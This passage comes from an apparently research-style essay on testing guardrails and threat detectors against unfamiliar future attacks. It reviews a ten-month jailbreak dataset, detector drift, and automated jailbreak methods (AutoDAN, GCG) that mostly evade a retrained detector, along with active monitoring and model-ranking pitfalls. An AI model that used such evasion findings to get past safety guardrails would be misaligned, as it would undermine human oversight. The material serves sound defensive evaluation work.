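Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, argues that even a time-ordered split is not a true test of future performance. Chemists use a model's predictions to choose which compounds to make, so using a new model changes the data collected next. A time-ordered split shows how well the model would do only "if it is never used in the decision-making process". Kearnes recommends letting the model help choose compounds and then measuring the results, which tests the whole selection process, including the chemists' judgement.

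Detectors also change what arrives next, but in security the change works against the model. Attackers copy and adapt attacks that worked, so new attacks can resemble earlier ones, but once a detector blocks those attacks, attackers have a reason to try something unrelated. Chemists have no such reason to leave the area a model covers when it works well, because they want its predictions to be right and a molecule's activity does not depend on what the model predicted.

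The drug studies are therefore good evidence that random splits overestimate performance, which malware researchers also found when they applied the *TESSERACT* rules. But the drug studies can't show whether a score on withheld categories will overestimate or underestimate performance on future threats.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of how a guardrail's performance changes as new attacks appear. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real chatbot conversations. The jailbreaks come from a website where users voted on prompts that worked, and from a collection of posts on forums and similar sites. The researchers checked and relabelled the forum collection by hand because many of its labels were wrong.

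They trained a detector built on a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of data, then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tested two versions that were retrained every week, one with correct labels from people and the other with the detector's own labels for that week's prompts. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole test period.

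| Updates after the first month | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's prompts were similar enough to earlier ones for the current version to label nearly all of them correctly, and the next version could learn from those labels. However, the method needed enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught with no retraining. Retraining with human labels still caught 99.8%.

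The dataset may understate the change. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse just 76 prompts from the voting website, each time with a different harmful request. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they simulated it by drawing ten a day, favouring prompts with many votes or fast-growing vote counts. A popular prompt could therefore reappear for months. The researchers also left out attacks spread over several turns and attacks written for a single request. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, so the dataset does not show how attackers adapt to defences, a problem that does not arise in chemistry.

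The detector did far worse on a different kind of attack. Piet and colleagues generated 2,800 prompts with two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which appears in the dataset. About three-quarters of the prompts got a harmful answer from the target language model. The regularly retrained detector caught 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts.

A second system, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It judges a prompt by its effects:

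1. It checks whether the language model's answer was harmful, and stops if it was not.
2. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it.
3. It combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and collects the answers.
4. It raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five types of harm.

This system needs no training on jailbreaks, so an unfamiliar style of attack doesn't put it at the same disadvantage. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts in the dataset, compared with 99.8% for the retrained detector. It caught 95.9% of the attempts that produced harmful answers, but it acts only after the language model has given one. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to bring new threats to analysts' attention rather than to block prompts automatically.

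An unchanged detector lost about five percentage points over nine months of ordinary change, while even an updated detector failed against a different kind of attack. The good scores on time-ordered tests did not predict this failure. A held-out category test might have predicted it, but only if the tester had withheld something as different from the rest of the data as AutoDAN and GCG were. Withholding one of the 76 prompts and training on the other 75 would probably have produced another high score.

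The failure doesn't show how often such a switch happens. Piet and colleagues chose the two methods because these differ from the attacks in the dataset. They had left automated attacks out partly because few people used them.

### How new the new attacks are

If most new attacks behave like old ones, a detector's failures on very unfamiliar categories will matter less often. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) studied 937 records of zero-day flaws and attacks from the past 20 years and concluded that the attacks usually exploit a new flaw but behave like earlier attacks.

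The main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. It had existed for more than eight years before it became public, and few people had expected a logging tool to give attackers a way in. But attackers used it to run their own code on other people's machines, a goal they had long pursued by other means.

The types of flaw have also been fairly stable. One of the databases, from Google's Project Zero, lists 380 flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. About 71% involve memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite or misuse its own memory. Memory corruption has been the most common type every year since 2015 and accounts for 52 of the 72 flaws patched in 2024 and 2025.

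The claim about familiar behaviour has a narrower basis than the 937 records suggest. The two large databases describe flaws in software, not what attackers did after exploiting them. To decide what was new about each attack, Jibunoh and colleagues relied on 42 incidents they had collected themselves from a recent four-year period. All three sources also omit attacks that nobody noticed, which may include those with the least familiar behaviour.

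If the finding is right, a held-out category test may be harder for a detector than a typical zero-day attack. A tester who withholds every port scan removes all the detector's examples of that behaviour. But if a real attacker breaks in through an unknown flaw and then scans the network, the detector can still draw on the port scans in its training data.

But an attack with a familiar goal can still be hard to detect. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that some zero-day attacks produce activity that looks statistically normal. One of their examples is Heartbleed, which exploited a flaw in encryption software. They conclude that people often overestimate how well detectors trained to spot unusual behaviour protect against zero-days, and they would put more effort into finding flaws before attackers do. A detector could score well on withheld families that generate obvious traffic and still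 miss an attack like Heartbleed.

The study covers conventional software, where the main types of attack have had decades to settle. Jailbreaks and prompt injections have a much shorter history, so new kinds may be more common among them.

### Predicting dangerous viruses

Virus researchers face a similar problem, since they want to know which newly found viruses could infect people before any do. Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021), in *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, trained models on the genomes of 861 virus species, each labelled by whether it was known to infect humans. They repeatedly divided the species into training and test sets and combined the best resulting models. With the cut-off they chose, the combined model identified 70.5% of the species that infect humans.

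They then applied it to 758 species that were not in their dataset. Of these, 113 came from samples taken from humans, and the model rated 80 (70.8%) as high or very high risk. This result was very close to the estimate.

The match is less impressive when false alarms are included. In the first evaluation, the model flagged 29.5% of the species with no record of infecting humans. Among the other 645 new species, all associated with animals, it flagged 313, or 49%. Some of those 313 may be able to infect humans undetected, so the number of errors is unknown. But the false-positive rate may have risen considerably while the detection rate stayed the same.

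The species in the second set were also not very novel. They were on an official list from April 2020 but missing from the training data, and some may have been known for years. The researchers had withheld individual species rather than whole virus families, and 36 of the 38 families in the second set had members in the training data.

Mollentze and colleagues also ran a test closer to holding out a category and then facing a real new threat. They report that their approach could have identified SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, as a relatively high-risk coronavirus without any knowledge of the related viruses already known to infect people. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers knew the answer when they ran the test.

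Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023) checked predictions about the same virus in more detail in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*. Their system, EVEscape, estimates which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. For this test, they trained it only on coronavirus sequences from before January 2020. They took the top 10% of its predictions for the part of the virus that attaches to human cells and counted how many of those mutations had appeared more than 100 times in a public database.

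Only 3% of the forecast's top predictions had come true by December 2020. By May 2023, 50% had, compared with 24% of the top predictions from an earlier computational method. Someone who checked after one year would have called the forecast a failure. A study of future threats could make the same mistake by stopping too soon, or by counting a category as harmless because nobody has used it yet.

In one way, viruses resemble attackers more than drug compounds do, because mutations that escape the body's defences tend to spread. But EVEscape predicts changes within a known group of viruses, so its task is more like following gradual changes in jailbreaks than like anticipating AutoDAN.

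Its success also depends on a limit to how viruses can change. A mutation that escapes antibodies must still leave the virus able to infect cells, and Thadani and colleagues built that requirement into the system. Active monitoring relies on a similar limit, because a jailbreak is useless to an attacker unless it gets harmful answers. Both systems use a feature that new threats must share with old ones.

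### The missing experiment for guardrails

None of the guardrail studies discussed so far compares a guardrail's leave-one-category-out scores with its performance on categories that appeared later. Islam and Surdeanu withheld four topics from LEG, but all four were long-established harms. Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's guardrail on threats from live traffic, but did not compare the results with a forecast from withheld categories. Piet and colleagues dated their jailbreaks, but did not withhold one type at a time.

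An experiment that filled this gap could run as follows.

1. People who did not build the guardrail list the known types of harmful request, set the boundaries between them, and record when each first appeared. A separate list does the same for types of jailbreak.
2. The researchers pick a cut-off date later than the training data of every model involved.
3. They run leave-one-category-out on the categories from before the cut-off, with the alarm threshold set on harmless inputs from the same period. They publish the average detection rate and a range for the next category before looking at any later data.
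4. They train the final guardrail on all the earlier categories and make no further changes to it.
5. They test it on every category that first appeared after the cut-off, using examples from the first few weeks of each, before it had many imitators. They also measure the false-positive rate on harmless inputs from those weeks.
6. They compare the forecast with the results, then repeat the whole procedure with other cut-off dates and other guardrails.

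Evaluators should also compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as the random-split score and the score on altered versions of known attacks. If the random-split score predicted the later results just as well, leave-one-category-out testing would not be worth the extra training.

The experiment would need many categories. Suppose that detection rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, as they did for the random forest in the network study. With 20 earlier categories and 10 later ones, the difference between the two averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so the researchers could detect only a very large bias. With 50 of each, the margin would be about 10 points. These figures treat the scores as independent, which is only approximately true.

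Few guardrail developers could name 50 types of harm that appeared after a recent date. Malware researchers are better placed, because their datasets contain dates and family names. In *EMBER2024*, for example, a researcher could withhold each training family in turn and compare the scores with results on families that appear only in the test period. This would show whether held-out scores predict results on later threats in at least one area of security, though the finding would not transfer directly to guardrails.

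The experiment as described still replays old data, so it is open to Kearnes's objection about time-ordered splits. The attackers in the records were not responding to the guardrail under test. To measure how attackers respond to it, a company would have to publish the forecast, deploy the guardrail, and then count the attacks that got past it. The guardrail's own alarms would not reveal those attacks, so the company would need people to check a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm, or a second system, such as active monitoring, that looks for harmful answers instead of suspicious prompts.

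## Whether the scores rank systems correctly

A builder choosing between two guardrails only needs to know which will catch more future threats, so a held-out category test could be useful even if its scores are inaccurate. If the test scores one guardrail at 80% and another at 60%, and they later catch 50% and 30% of the instances of a new threat, a builder who picked the higher-scoring guardrail still chose the better one.

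### When familiar data predicts the order

Vaze and colleagues found that the classifiers best at sorting known classes were usually also best at spotting unknown ones. On the standard open-set benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unknown ones was 0.95. But that figure pools several datasets, so it partly reflects that some datasets are easier on both measures. The ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark is a better test because all models are tested on the same classes. There, the correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for hard unknown classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

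Because of this relationship, better training changed the published rankings. Longer training and other standard improvements raised the simplest method's AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.577 to 0.827, above the published scores of more elaborate methods. When Vaze and colleagues also improved the training of a leading rival, its average score was almost identical to that of their best simple method. Much of the earlier ranking apparently reflected how carefully researchers had trained each system.

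In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar regularity when the classes stayed the same but the images came from another source. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. After they rescaled both axes, a straight line explained at least 99% of the variation for four alternative CIFAR-10 test sets. The models lost accuracy on the new images but mostly kept their ranking.

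In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *k* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve and *k* depends on the change in the data. If *k* is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 88% and one with 90% falls to 82%, so the first stays ahead. The proof assumes that the direction of the change has nothing to do with the models. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the relationship can break down.

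Where this pattern holds, a random split already ranks the systems correctly, so a builder gains nothing by withholding categories. The extra training that withholding requires is worthwhile only if some systems handle new categories better or worse than their random-split scores suggest.

### When the order changes

Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images, using images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

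The ranking can even reverse, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same tissue images and retrained the last layer of ten networks for different lengths of time. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. Comparing only models trained for the same length of time hid this pattern, which helps explain why earlier studies had missed it. Teney and colleagues also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets. A reversal can happen when a model relies on a clue, such as the background of a photograph, that helps on familiar data but misleads on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled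 examples combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting how well a model will do on new data still fail when a group of examples has a strong but misleading link between an attribute and the label. Without such a link, the order they predicted agreed fairly well with the true one.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence for guardrails. Sim and Park used seven safety benchmarks to train probes on the internal activations of nine language models to recognise unsafe prompts. They tested the probes on an ordinary split, then withheld each benchmark in turn from training and tested on it. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine models.

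| Probe | Ordinary split | Mean of seven withheld benchmarks | ToxicChat withheld | DoNotAnswer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.798 | 0.974 |
| Fitted boundaries, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.799 | 0.933 |
| Changes between layers | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.818 | 0.968 |
| Fitted boundary, best layer | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.880 |
| Class averages, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.868 |

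The class-average probe scores a prompt by its position between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one. It was the worst of the five on the ordinary split, so a builder who looked only at that split would have rejected it, yet it was the best on three of the seven withheld benchmarks. A builder who withheld only ToxicChat would have chosen it, even though it did worst of all on DoNotAnswer.

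Sim and Park attribute the change in ranking to how the probes separate safe from unsafe prompts. The probe with a fitted boundary separated the training prompts more sharply than the class-average probe, but it kept only 31% of that separation on the three benchmarks they considered hardest, while the class-average probe kept 92%. These benchmarks differ in source and style as well as in the harms they cover, so the result may not hold for withheld categories.

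### Choosing models with withheld domains

Researchers have also tested directly whether withheld data helps to choose a model for something new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, used seven image datasets, each divided into domains. A domain is a source or style, such as photographs or cartoons, and every domain in a dataset contains the same classes. They set aside one domain for the final test, trained many versions of a classifier on the others, and chose among the versions in three ways:

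1. **Training-domain validation.** Reserve a fifth of the examples from each training domain and choose the version that is most accurate on all the reserved examples together. This is a random split.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out.** Withhold each training domain in turn, average the accuracies on the withheld domains, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain with those settings on all the training domains.
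3. **Test-domain validation.** Choose the version that is most accurate on reserved examples from the final test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid method, because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen. They included it to see how much better selection could be.

The study compared nine training algorithms with 20 random settings for each, and repeated the whole comparison three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives the final accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the average error. The last column is calculated from the published results.

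| Selection method | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Leave-one-domain-out made worse choices than the random split, mostly because of Colored MNIST, a dataset in which a digit's colour is a clue to its label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) notes that colour and label are correlated in the same direction in two of the three domains and in the opposite direction in the third. If the final test uses one of the two domains that agree, the training domains are the other one and the reversed one. A model that relies on colour fails on whichever of these the tester withholds, so the procedure probably favours a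 model that has learned almost nothing.

Leave-one-domain-out assumes that the training and test domains come from one pool, an assumption poorly supported by three domains when one is reversed. On the other six datasets the two selection methods were within a point of each other, so withholding domains did little harm but didn't help. A better ranking may also have offered little gain, since no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any selection method.

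These benchmarks may no longer be hard enough to rank large models. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the domains in standard benchmarks are not very different from one another, and CLIP already classifies many of the images well without training on them, possibly because similar images were in its pretraining data. A high rank could therefore reflect what a model saw in pretraining.

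In theory, too, no method can always guarantee a useful error rate on an unrestricted new domain without any data from it (*Rural Readiness*, 2026). The paper instead aims for a classifier that does about as well on the new domain as the classifiers that do reasonably well on every known one. This goal is comparative, like a ranking, but it doesn't establish how well any of them will do on the new domain.

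### Ranking by altered data

Testers sometimes rank systems on altered examples because altering examples is easier than collecting new ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether this works. Some conditions artificially changed the images, such as by adding blur or simulated fog, and others used unmodified images from new sources.

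More accurate models tend to do better on everything, so the researchers measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy expected from its ordinary score.

If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 70% on the new images, a model with the same ordinary accuracy that scores 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points. The researchers compared models' effective robustness to artificial changes with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected to match the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, fog and similar changes, and −0.05 for small changes designed to fool the model, so a model's robustness to artificial changes was almost no guide to its robustness on ImageNetV2.

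Their results also show that the choice of examples can distort a ranking. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A test set built from one guardrail's mistakes would similarly put that guardrail at a disadvantage against other guardrails.

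*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* applied the same question to its four network detectors. Robustness to altered attacks put XGBoost a fraction ahead of the random forest, and the transformer ahead of the convolutional network. Withholding families reversed both pairs. Each detector's rank therefore differed by one place between the two tests, and Spearman's rank correlation is

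ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.60,

where *d* is the difference between a detector's two ranks and *n* is the number of detectors. Five of the 24 possible orders would agree at least this well, so *p* = 0.21. Treating the 20 combinations of detector and random seed as independent would have given *p* < 0.001, but they come from only four detectors. Both tests put the tree-based detectors above the neural networks. For a choice between the two tree-based detectors, robustness was no help, although the random forest caught almost twice as many attacks from withheld families.

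The detectors' ranking on withheld families was more consistent than their detection rates. The random forest did at least as well as every other detector on all six families. On the second dataset, XGBoost's average was much higher, but the three detectors tested there ranked in the same order.

Comparing two detectors on the same families also removes some uncertainty, because a family that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Across the six families, the random forest's detection rate averaged 36 percentage points higher than XGBoost's, with a standard 95% interval of 5 to 67 points. If the families were a fair sample of future ones, this would be reasonable evidence that the random forest is better on average, even though six families are too few to estimate precisely how many attacks it will catch. For a single new family, the interval runs from the random forest doing 47 points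 worse to it doing 100 points better, so XGBoost could still do better on the next one.

### How the measure changes the winner

The winner of a test can depend on the measure used. With port scans held out in the network study, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the scans at a false-positive rate of 1%. As with the weapons requests in the invented guardrail example, most port scans looked more suspicious than most harmless traffic, but not suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

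On average across the six withheld families, XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC than the random forest (0.966 against 0.963) but caught only about half as many attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A builder who ranked the two by AUROC might have picked the much weaker detector. Of the two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, the autoencoder had the higher AUROC, but the isolation forest caught more attacks.

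AUROC can make an important difference look small even when it ranks systems in the right order. On Sim and Park's three hardest withheld benchmarks, a version of their probe that used only distances to the class averages had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.821 for the full version. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the simpler version caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts and the full version 29.1%.

A measure that works on familiar data can also fail on new data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared saved versions of a model from different points in its training. Perplexity is low when a model gives the right answers a high probability. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity also gave better answers, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and F1. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities, because even a few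 very confident mistakes make perplexity high.

### Tuning against the same categories

A ranking also becomes less reliable each time a builder uses the scores to change a detector. Suppose a builder withholds port scans, sees a poor score, adds a feature that counts how many ports each computer contacts, and keeps it because the score rises. The detector still has not trained on port scans, but the builder has designed it partly to catch them. After enough rounds, the withheld categories have shaped the detector much as training data would, and its score on them no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar threats.

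Even random changes can raise the score if a team keeps the best result. Suppose every version of a detector would average 60% in the long run, but individual results have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 5 versions will score about 66% on average, and the best of 100 about 73%. If one team tries 100 versions and another tries 5, the first team's detector will appear about 7 points better, even though the two are equally good. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same 20 attempts, partly to limit how much each could learn from the test domain when they used that domain for selection. They also suggest adding random noise to the reported accuracy, so that small differences reveal less about the test data.

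A more dependable safeguard is to keep some categories out of the process altogether:

1. Before building anything, divide the categories into a development group and a final group, keeping close relatives together.
2. Withhold development categories in turn to compare features, settings and detectors.
3. Fix every choice, including the alarm threshold and the measure.
4. Train the chosen detectors on the development group, test them once on the final group, and publish the result whatever it is.

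This leaves fewer categories for each purpose. A builder with six families could perhaps spare two, which is too few to rank detectors with any confidence. If a program makes all the tuning choices, the builder can instead repeat the whole tuning process six times, hiding a different family from it each time. This does not work for choices people make, because they cannot forget what they learned from the other rounds.

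A final group also stays untouched only until someone publishes results on it. Researchers have had years to see which features and models do well on the attacks in CIC-IDS2017, for example. Someone who tests a new detector on it only once may still be using a design that others chose because it worked on those same attack families. A new final group, preferably one that outsiders have kept secret, would remove that advantage until its results are published too.
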